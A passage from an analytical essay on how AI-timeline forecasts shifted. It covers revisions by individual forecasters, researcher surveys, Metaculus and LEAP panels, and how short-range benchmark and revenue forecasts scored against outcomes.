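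The medians also don't show how the tails of the forecasts changed. Between December and August, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder moved by more than two years, but his 10th percentile stayed at mid-2027. His 90th percentile moved from 2085 to 2070. By August, Kokotajlo had become very confident that the Automated Coder would arrive soon. His 90th percentile was April 2030, about 40 years earlier than that of Lifland, his closest colleague.

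### Cotra lowers the bar

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a human brain, and when somebody could afford it. It forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own median was about 2050.

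In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Ajeya Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her most important reason was a change in what she was forecasting. She had imagined an AI that could do nearly everything a remote scientist does, but now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting AIs could soon automate the rest of science. She also came to think that such an AI would not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, which would make it cheaper to train.

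Actual AI progress came lower on the list. Deep learning had not hit a wall, which she had mostly expected, and some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted. She also corrected a mistake. Her report had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At the rate of improvement she had assumed, a doubling every two and a half years, that is worth about eight years of falling prices. (The effect on her median was smaller, since prices were only one part of the model.)

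Cotra acknowledged social pressures in both directions. A large revision would make her old forecast look unreasonable, which gave her a motive to move too little. But most of her friends believed in short timelines, and for two years she had constantly heard that hers were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, though she thought almost everyone outside her circle would have called them too short. She also spent most of her time imagining worlds in which AI moved fast. She did not know how to correct for any of this.

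Her later forecasts are for different milestones. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue with Kokotajlo and Erdil, her median for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs was 13 years away, or about 2036. In February 2026 she told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI would probably become better than any human expert at every remote task in the early 2030s. This milestone is harder, but her date for it is earlier, so she must have shortened her timeline by at least a few years.

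In January 2026, other forecasters, including some Cotra considered more bullish than herself, told her that her estimate of a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year was a bit high. In March, the estimate seemed about right to her again, and she stood by it.

### Barnett and Hinton

Barnett explained his revision in *Updating my AI timelines* (December 2022), partly because people had begun to think of him as "a long AI timelines guy" after he offered a bet. He had believed that language models would struggle with long chains of reasoning, where one wrong step spoils the result. Using ChatGPT changed his mind, though he didn't think it was a big advance over its predecessors. He had tried those but prompted them badly, so he saw his update as correcting his own ignorance.

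He gave several other reasons. A model he had built gave a median of 2037, and he trusted it more than his intuition. He had underestimated how much companies might spend on training. He cut the delay he expected from regulation from 20 years to between 3 and 10. Almost everyone else had also moved towards shorter timelines, and he thought he should too, even after allowing for a bandwagon effect. His new median of 2047 accounted for possible regulation, catastrophes and a 15% chance that his overall view was wrong. Without those, he leaned towards a date before 2039.

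By March 2025 Barnett was arguing the other side, taking the short-timelines role in a podcast conversation with Erdil, Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. A second-hand account, *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, gives 2035 to 2040 as his median for when economic growth will exceed 5% a year. His 2022 median was for growth above 30%, which would presumably come later, so we can't tell from the two dates whether he had changed his forecast.

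Hinton's revision was larger and much less precise. In March 2023 he told CBS News that he had until recently thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away, and now thought it might be 20 years or less. In May, after leaving Google, he told the New York Times that his old estimate had been 30 to 50 years or even longer. That month he put his new estimate at 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". His main reason was that digital systems might be a better form of intelligence than brains, since thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and share it all.

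Hinton's memory of his old forecast changed by about a decade in two months, which is a good reason to prefer dates that people wrote down at the time. He was still giving his new range as 5 to 20 years in August 2025, so its earliest and latest dates were both two years later than when he first gave it.

### LeCun and Erdil

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, is probably the best-known sceptic of short timelines. He has consistently argued that large language models will not reach human-level intelligence because they do not learn how the physical world works. He left Meta to start a company that builds systems meant to learn this.

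LeCun's dates are vaguer and perhaps less sceptical than his reputation suggests. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the work needed for human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. That October he wrote on X that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though it could take much longer. The second estimate sounds shorter, but he attached no probabilities to either. Taken at face value, it is close to Lifland's median of January 2035. LeCun and Lifland disagree far more about how AI will reach human level, and how dangerous it will be, than about which decade it will happen in.

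Erdil gives numbers, and they have moved more than one might expect. In the 2023 dialogue, his median for automating 99% of remote jobs was 40 years away. In April 2025 he and Besiroglu told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI was about three decades off, but Erdil put AI that can do literally everything a remote worker does at around 2045. That is 18 years earlier than his date for a slightly easier milestone. (The two men were starting Mechanize, a company whose aim is to automate all work.)

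In a later comment on *AI Timelines*, a reader who reviewed the dialogue thought that AI had advanced substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario, and that Kokotajlo had been somewhat too aggressive about 2024. But fast progress on benchmarks need not change Erdil's timelines as much as other people's. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that a person can have long timelines without expecting slow improvement on benchmarks, if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize.

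### Counting the revisions

Forecasters moved their dates earlier in 18 of the 23 revisions in the table and later in the other five. Kokotajlo and Lifland made those five revisions between February 2025 and January 2026.

| Size of change | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 7 | 0 |
| More than two years, but under ten | 3 | 0 |
| Two years or less | 7 | 5 |
| Unknown (Barnett) | 1 | 0 |

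The shifts to later dates look small partly because the dates were already near. In January 2025 Kokotajlo's median was about two and a half years away, and a year later it was almost five years away. His date had moved by only three and a half years, but his expected wait had doubled. In 2020 he had shortened his expected wait from about thirty years to ten.

The smallest changes in a forecaster's dates may mean nothing. Cotra wrote in 2022 that she would have given meaningfully different numbers on different days. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, but called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable".

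The revisions also depend on one another. Kokotajlo changed his date in 2020 after reworking Cotra's spreadsheet, in February 2025 because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, and in August 2025 after talking to Greenblatt. Lifland thinks Cotra's revision may have contributed to his, and Barnett changed his date partly because others had changed theirs. The doubling time in Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast was a compromise between his opinion and those of Lifland and Greenblatt. Treating 18 moves in the same direction as 18 separate pieces of evidence therefore counts some of the same reasoning several times.

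People who publish their revisions are not typical of people with views about AI. Two professional forecasters who work together made 18 of the 23 changes, and most of the six have argued about timelines with each other. Someone whose date never changes, such as Legg with his 2028, has no revision to publish. LeCun, most sceptics and most working AI researchers are missing from the table because they do not state medians. The large share of earlier dates is therefore poor evidence about the field, though it is good evidence about a small, highly engaged circle.

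A list of dates also omits changes of mind that offset each other. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's January post argued that forecasters should report where they now disagree with their past selves, because that would be more interesting than the new date. During 2025, the reader had revised their expectations about new training methods, the olympiad results and company spending on data centres, but their median for AGI was 2032 or 2033, perhaps only a year earlier than before.

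## Have surveys and forecasting platforms moved in the same direction?

Published revisions come from a small circle of people who often argue about AI, while surveys and forecasting platforms reach thousands of others. Survey and platform forecasts moved towards earlier dates in 2022 and 2023, as did those of most individual forecasters, but since then they have not always moved in the same direction.

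### Asking the researchers

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, all led by Katja Grace. The central question is when HLMI will be feasible, assuming science continues without major disruption. The table covers the first three rounds. Its 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and those for the other two rounds come mainly from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

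| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The median date for HLMI barely moved between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) describes the timeline as "about eight years shorter" than in 2016, because the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. But six of those eight years were the time that had passed between the surveys. The median date then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers also gave earlier dates for many narrower milestones.

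The fourth round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle ends "sooner than we thought", so the predicted dates probably moved earlier again. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054, but it did so in 2026.

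Most of the people AI Impacts invites to its surveys do not respond, and those who do may hold different views from those who don't. Grace's *FAQ* reports that the invitations mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that the 2023 respondents could earn $50. It also reports that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and that those who did respond expected HLMI earlier than other respondents. A complete sample might therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

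### Changed minds or different people?

Each round is largely a new sample, so the 13-year fall does not mean that the typical researcher moved by 13 years. Suppose some researchers give HLMI an 80% chance of arriving by 2047 and the rest give it 30%. If the first group grows from a fifth of the sample to two-fifths, the average chance rises from 40% to 50% and the median date becomes 2047, even if no researcher has changed their forecast.

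AI Impacts changed its sample in 2023, when it began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two. Grace says the wider group gave similar answers about existential risk, which is mildly reassuring but isn't evidence about dates. But the change in who answered would have to be very large to produce the whole fall in little more than a year, and the release of ChatGPT had just given researchers an obvious reason to reconsider.

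*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) resurveyed respondents from the 2016 survey in late 2019, repeating the original HLMI question. Their combined median had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, so it may be noise, but it gives no sign that individuals' forecasts were getting earlier before 2020. Newly invited researchers gave a median of 2060 for a slightly easier milestone, machines that do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker.

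More recent evidence about individuals comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The panel includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question twice, nine months apart, the second time in spring 2026. The question was how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture.

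The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Among the participants, 15% went up by more than a point, 11% went down by more than a point, and 74% stayed within one point of their first answer. Many larger moves therefore cancelled out, leaving a small rise in the averages. The same could be true of the AI researchers' dates, but comparing two separate samples can't show whether it is.

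### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts instead asks some respondents, chosen at random, when every occupation will be fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 their median date was 2116, 69 years after the median date for HLMI, although it is hard to see which occupation would be left once machines can do every task better and more cheaply.

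Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the gap cannot be due to more cautious people getting the occupation question. Slow adoption should not explain it either, since both questions are about what is feasible. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked what respondents thought the intervening decades would be like, with AIs better than people at everything, including AI research. The researchers at AI Impacts were also puzzled. One possible explanation is that respondents to the occupation question consider particular jobs before all jobs, which may bring the hard cases to mind.

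Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the median date for automating all occupations moved 26 years later. Someone who saw only the answers about occupations would have concluded that researchers were losing confidence in AI.

A smaller framing effect is that respondents tend to give later forecasts when asked for a probability instead of a year. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes both versions of the question. In one, respondents name the years by which HLMI will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. In the other, they give its chance of existing within certain numbers of years. In 2016, the median answer for when the chance would reach 50% was 40 years, but people asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%.

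AI Impacts combines all these answers by fitting a curve to each person's forecast and averaging the curves. The average can differ widely from the typical researcher's forecast. If 60 people give HLMI a 10% chance by some year and 40 give it 90%, the average is 42% and the median is 10%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, found that switching from averages to medians changed the results a great deal, but reported very low confidence that this was an improvement. It also merged the task and occupation questions, with moderate confidence. That gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

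The 2047 figure therefore depends heavily on which question was asked. The 13-year change between rounds is more reliable because the questions stayed almost identical, but it is much smaller than the 69-year gap between two questions in the same round.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Forecasters on Metaculus can revise their forecasts at any time, so the combined forecast forms a continuous series. The site has two long-running questions about AGI, and each requires a single system to meet four conditions.

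| Ability | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI", the stricter question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text Turing test of the kind set for the Loebner Prize, a former annual contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, images and audio |
| Knowledge or reasoning | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | At least 75% in every MMLU subject and 90% on average |
| Mathematics or programming | Beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam | 90% on the interview-level problems in APPS, with its first answer |
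| Games or robotics | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions |

In early 2020, the median forecast for weakly general AI was around 2051. It fell most steeply in the spring of 2022, by roughly a decade, around the time Google announced its PaLM language model and DeepMind announced Gato. It fell again in early 2023, around the release of GPT-4, and The Decoder later reported a median of January 2026. The median for the stricter question fell from about fifty years away in 2020 to the early 2030s by the spring of 2023.

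AI Impacts ran its 2022 survey just after the first of these falls, and the researchers' median for HLMI was still only a year earlier than in 2016. Their big change came in the next survey. The Metaculus forecasters moved first, perhaps because they were already following AI news with this question in mind, while many researchers may not have thought about a date since they were last asked.

After 2023, the forecast for the weaker question moved later instead. When a trader opened Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was 23 June 2028, according to Metaculus. The forecast date had slipped by more than two and a half years during a period of very fast progress. In the second half of the year, it came forward by about nine months, to 3 September 2027.

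### Has AI already met the weaker conditions?

A simple reason for the delay is that 18 October 2025 passed without a ruling. Whether AI had met the conditions by then is arguable. GPT-4 beat about 89% of students on SAT mathematics in 2023 and scored 87.5% on the pronoun puzzles, just short of the threshold. In 2025, judges mistook GPT-4.5 for a human most of the time, but the conversations were short.

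One Manifold trader bet against a success by the end of 2025 because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. Under Metaculus's version of that requirement, the same AI should be able to play the game and describe what it is doing, which is meant to rule out a game-playing program attached to a chatbot. Another trader declined to bet because the Manifold question relied on the agreement of "industry experts", whom the trader considered biased.

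An even more awkward condition is that the AI must have seen fewer than ten SAT papers in training. This made sense in 2020 as a way to exclude memorised answers, but a company that trains its models on much of the internet can hardly show that it has followed the rule. The Loebner contest has also not run since 2019, so nobody can simply enter it and win.

There seems to be a strong case that current AI has the ability to pass. The conditions were supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person, and AI now proves theorems that have defeated professional mathematicians. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that AI could also handle Montezuma's Revenge. But read literally, the terms require someone to demonstrate all four abilities in one system, and an AI company gains little by doing so. The Metaculus median is therefore now partly a forecast of when someone will run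 the tests and persuade the moderators to accept them.

The model car makes the stricter question harder to satisfy, since AI is weaker at robotics than at exams. Some people still think the bar is too low. Traders in *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a very small Manifold market, gave a 76% chance that the first AI to meet the Metaculus terms would not deserve the name AGI. The market's creator worried that a rigid model could pass every test without being able to develop new abilities for itself.

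### Shift and spread

Forecasts on Metaculus have narrowed as well as shifted. The ranges below cover the middle half of the forecasters' combined distribution. The 2025 figures come from Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, and date from about the time of OpenAI's o3 model.

| Question | When | Median | Middle half | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | First half of 2026 | June 2028 | Nov 2026 – Mar 2032 | 5.3 years |
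| Weakly general AI | Second half of 2026 | Sept 2027 | Sept 2026 – Nov 2029 | 3.1 years |
| Stricter question | About 2025 | Mid-2030 | 2026 – 2039 | About 13 years |
| Stricter question | Second half of 2026 | Nov 2030 | Mar 2028 – Oct 2036 | 8.5 years |

The median for the stricter question ended up almost where it had been, but the range shrank by about a third, from both ends. For the weaker question, the range narrowed because the late end moved more than two years earlier, while the early end moved only seven weeks earlier. The early end was already close to the present, and forecasters can't put any probability on dates that have passed.

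The AI researchers' forecasts show a similar pattern up to the median date. The gap between the dates for a 10% and a 50% chance of HLMI shrank from 36 years in 2016 to 31 in 2022 and 20 in 2023. Most of the narrowing came from the median, which moved 14 years earlier between 2016 and 2023, while the 10% date moved two years later.

A narrower range need not mean that people agree more. The variance of a pooled forecast, which measures how widely its dates are scattered, has two parts:

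pooled variance = average variance of each person's own forecast + variance of people's central dates

The range of forecasts can shrink because each forecaster has become more confident, even if they disagree with each other as much as before. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half the variation in the first LEAP surveys to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. If the same split held for a forecast of AGI, complete agreement on the central date would halve the variance but reduce the standard deviation by only 29%, so most of the spread would remain.

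The groups are still far apart. In the spring of 2026, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming the panel does agree, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

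Those dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50/80), halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. That puts their unconditional median in the late 2050s, more than 25 years after the Metaculus median for the stricter question.

Definitions explain only part of that difference. Assembling a model car and passing old exams is much easier than outperforming professionals in every office job. But AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives results from a forecasting survey for 2025 in which the median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030, and that milestone is at least as demanding as LEAP's. The survey's respondents were volunteers, though, and they may well expect AGI sooner than a panel of economists and scientists.

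The LEAP experts gave their dates about half a year before the METR report on Anthropic. After the report, Lifland and colleagues all moved their forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. Previously, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz lists others who moved earlier that month, such as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and many who remained sceptical. If the pattern of 2022 repeats, the wider group of experts will follow after a delay.

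## How accurate were short-range forecasts, and did the scores change minds?

It will take decades to find out how accurate the LEAP experts' date of 2050 was, but forecasts for the next year or two can be checked much sooner. Several groups have collected and scored such forecasts since 2021. Most of the big misses were underestimates of how well AI would do.

### A contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who leads a machine-learning research group at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accurate probabilities. They predicted the best score any AI would have on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt 2022) reports the first year's results.

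| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool an AI | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH result came from Google's Minerva, the model that made Barnett doubt his bets. Google announced it on the last day the forecasts covered, and the forecasters would have looked much better if the deadline had been a day earlier. But the results on both MATH and MMLU were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions, so the forecasts were overconfident as well as too low.

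Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may explain part of the MMLU miss but not the MATH miss. Lifland, who took part, thought the MATH score of 50.3% would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit, and called his forecast quite poor. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record. Its members could enter any distribution, and they gave only about a one in four chance that AI would score above 50% by 2026.

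Steinhardt did no better. In 2021 he was surprised that the Hypermind forecasters expected 52% on MATH by 2025, and he wasn't sure that the top of his own range would have reached 50%. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. A commenter on his post suggested looking at what usually happens to new benchmarks. On one language test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Hardly anyone had tried MATH yet, so a wide range would have been sensible.

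After this result, Steinhardt recorded his own forecasts in July 2022. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that they did well. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score was at the 66th. When he reviewed his reasoning, he found that he had identified most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that companies train larger models on more data.

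Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU again. In the summer of 2022 their median for the following June was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out in public that combining the strengths of two existing models ought to give about 74%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. (One forecaster had stayed out of the MMLU question because he already knew GPT-4's result, so the contest lost one of its best-informed participants.)

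An analysis for Open Philanthropy of a Metaculus tournament, which also had prize money, likewise found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The deadlines for 38 of those questions have passed. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

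| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' figure for olympiad gold was close to the 8% that Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky. Both groups' forecasts were too low for all four outcomes, but the superforecasters' were much lower. Someone who had trusted the groups equally should have come to favour the experts, but by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying the four ratios together. That calculation assumes the outcomes were independent, and they were far from independent because better language models lay behind all of them.

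The two groups were nevertheless almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Superforecasters partly made up for their AI forecasts on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. The median superforecaster predicted that plants capturing carbon dioxide from the air would remove 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters were also closer on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They leaned towards less change than the experts did on all six of these questions, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate. How good they seem at forecasting technology therefore depends a lot on which technologies the organisers ask about.

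Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says this was partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

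### A good year for a bullish crowd

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited 421 people through X and its newsletter to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The forecasters were self-selected and mostly early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. The results below come from Epoch AI.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
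|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real faults in software | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard problems with checkable answers | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
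| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters did far better on benchmarks than those of 2021, and even overshot on SWE-bench. Their near-perfect FrontierMath median of 40% is less impressive than it looks, because it combined forecasts that were too low with others that were too high. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the median of the forecasts made before o3 had already been exceeded by the end of 2024, a year early. People who answered after o3 guessed somewhat too high.

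Respondents' largest error was to underestimate revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure of. For RE-Bench and SWE-bench, 87% of these ranges contained the result, so respondents had been slightly too cautious there, but for revenue only 58% of the ranges contained it.

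Cotra came third out of the 421. She thought she had been somewhat too bullish about benchmarks, having overestimated progress on nearly all of them, and much too bearish about revenue, which she had forecast at about $17 billion. She noted that people are usually thought to do the opposite, underestimating test scores and overestimating how useful AI will be.

### LEAP and the faster trend

LEAP's panel of 339 experts is smaller but more varied than AI Digest's group, and so far its forecasts have been too cautious. Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, joined the panel that August. In his October 2026 review, Todd says he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most panelists did. AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, which was about the actual score. By September 2026 the score was 94%,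 close to the 97% Todd had forecast for 2030.

He made a similar mistake on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. He forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI scored 53% a year before that date. The panel disagreed about this benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on the benchmark's hard problems by 2030.

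Todd blames two habits for his low forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often set them halfway between the new trend and the older, slower one. He had also read benchmark scores as if every percentage point were equally hard to gain. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. Continuing to add two points a year would bring it to 10% after another three years, while continuing to double the odds of solving a problem each year would bring it to 25%.

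The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon suggest that others were also hedging between the two trends. The Forecasting Research Institute opened a survey on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was an hour and a half. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

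The experts' median implied that horizons would double about every seven months. METR had estimated a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, although that was for 50% horizons. At that rate, a horizon of an hour and a half in April would grow to 5.8 hours by the end of December. Todd had forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and in October he thought his forecast was on track. Here too, extending the recent trend would have been more accurate than most of the experts' forecasts.

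Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may have been too high.

### Twenty-nine years in under two

The least accurate forecasts were about mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. These are seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each (one was solved long before modern AI). AI solved a problem of this kind in less than two years, rather than the expected 29 or so.

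OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, probably the most famous problem in mathematics, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof was 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that it passed several proof-checking programs.

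Hardly anyone forecast this accurately. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027. He had suspected that answering FrontierMath's hard questions, which have known answers, might be quite different from having a new idea, and he now counts that suspicion among his errors. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to expect it, and said so in July 2025. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

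LEAP's forecasts are harder to score because the question had strict rules for what counted as a solution. The panel gave about a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2030, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives 60% by 2040. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains his answer in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A problem counts as solved only once the Clay Institute recognizes the solution, which requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. He therefore gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

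Mayland's 2% will almost certainly earn an excellent score, even though AI solved two of the problems before 2027 began, because he was forecasting the institute's formal recognition of a solution and was right about it. The same rules may have lowered other panelists' answers for 2030, so their 20% is not an exact measure of how capable they thought AI would be. A small Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), had a median of December 2035 among 17 forecasters before the proofs appeared. It requires an AI working independently, so the Riemann proof might not count. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The researchers' date of 2054 is the clearest error, because a two-year wait for a committee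 can't explain a miss of almost three decades.

### Company leaders and AI 2027

Mayland differed from the rest of the panel mainly because of a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In early 2025 Hassabis said his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype, and he gave the remark more weight than anything else when forecasting 2030. The first solution came about 20 months later, but from OpenAI.

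This fits Todd's finding that leaders of AI companies were the only group to be mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted within six months took six to eighteen. Some of their claims were much further off. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* puts the actual share at about 40% of all code and 20–25% of production code. Todd also worked out his rule after seeing the results, so it has yet to be tested on new predictions.

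The predictions in AI 2027 were also too early, but they are still among the most accurate of the period. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in their scenario. At that pace, the world would be roughly two to five months behind the scenario sixteen months after publication. Revenue, however, was ahead of the scenario, in which the largest AI company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's actual figure that month was about $65 billion.

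AI 2027 was closer to the truth than readers who complained in 2025 that it was absurdly fast, at least for the scenario's first year and a half. The part in which AI takes over AI research is still in the future.

### Cotra's ten tasks

Cotra made new predictions in January 2026. She expected the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year to be 24 hours, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By November it was about a working week on METR's revised tasks. She also expected AI to score around 80% on FrontierMath by December, and it had passed that score by September.

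She also chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She was about 80% confident that AI would manage each easier task by the end of 2026, and about 20% confident for each harder one. She scored all ten early, in August.

| Area | Easier task | By August | Harder task | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Slay the Spire 2, as well as a top player | Not done |
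| Logistics | A child's birthday party | Unclear | A wedding with 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Close | A film of over ten minutes, fit for a festival | Not done |
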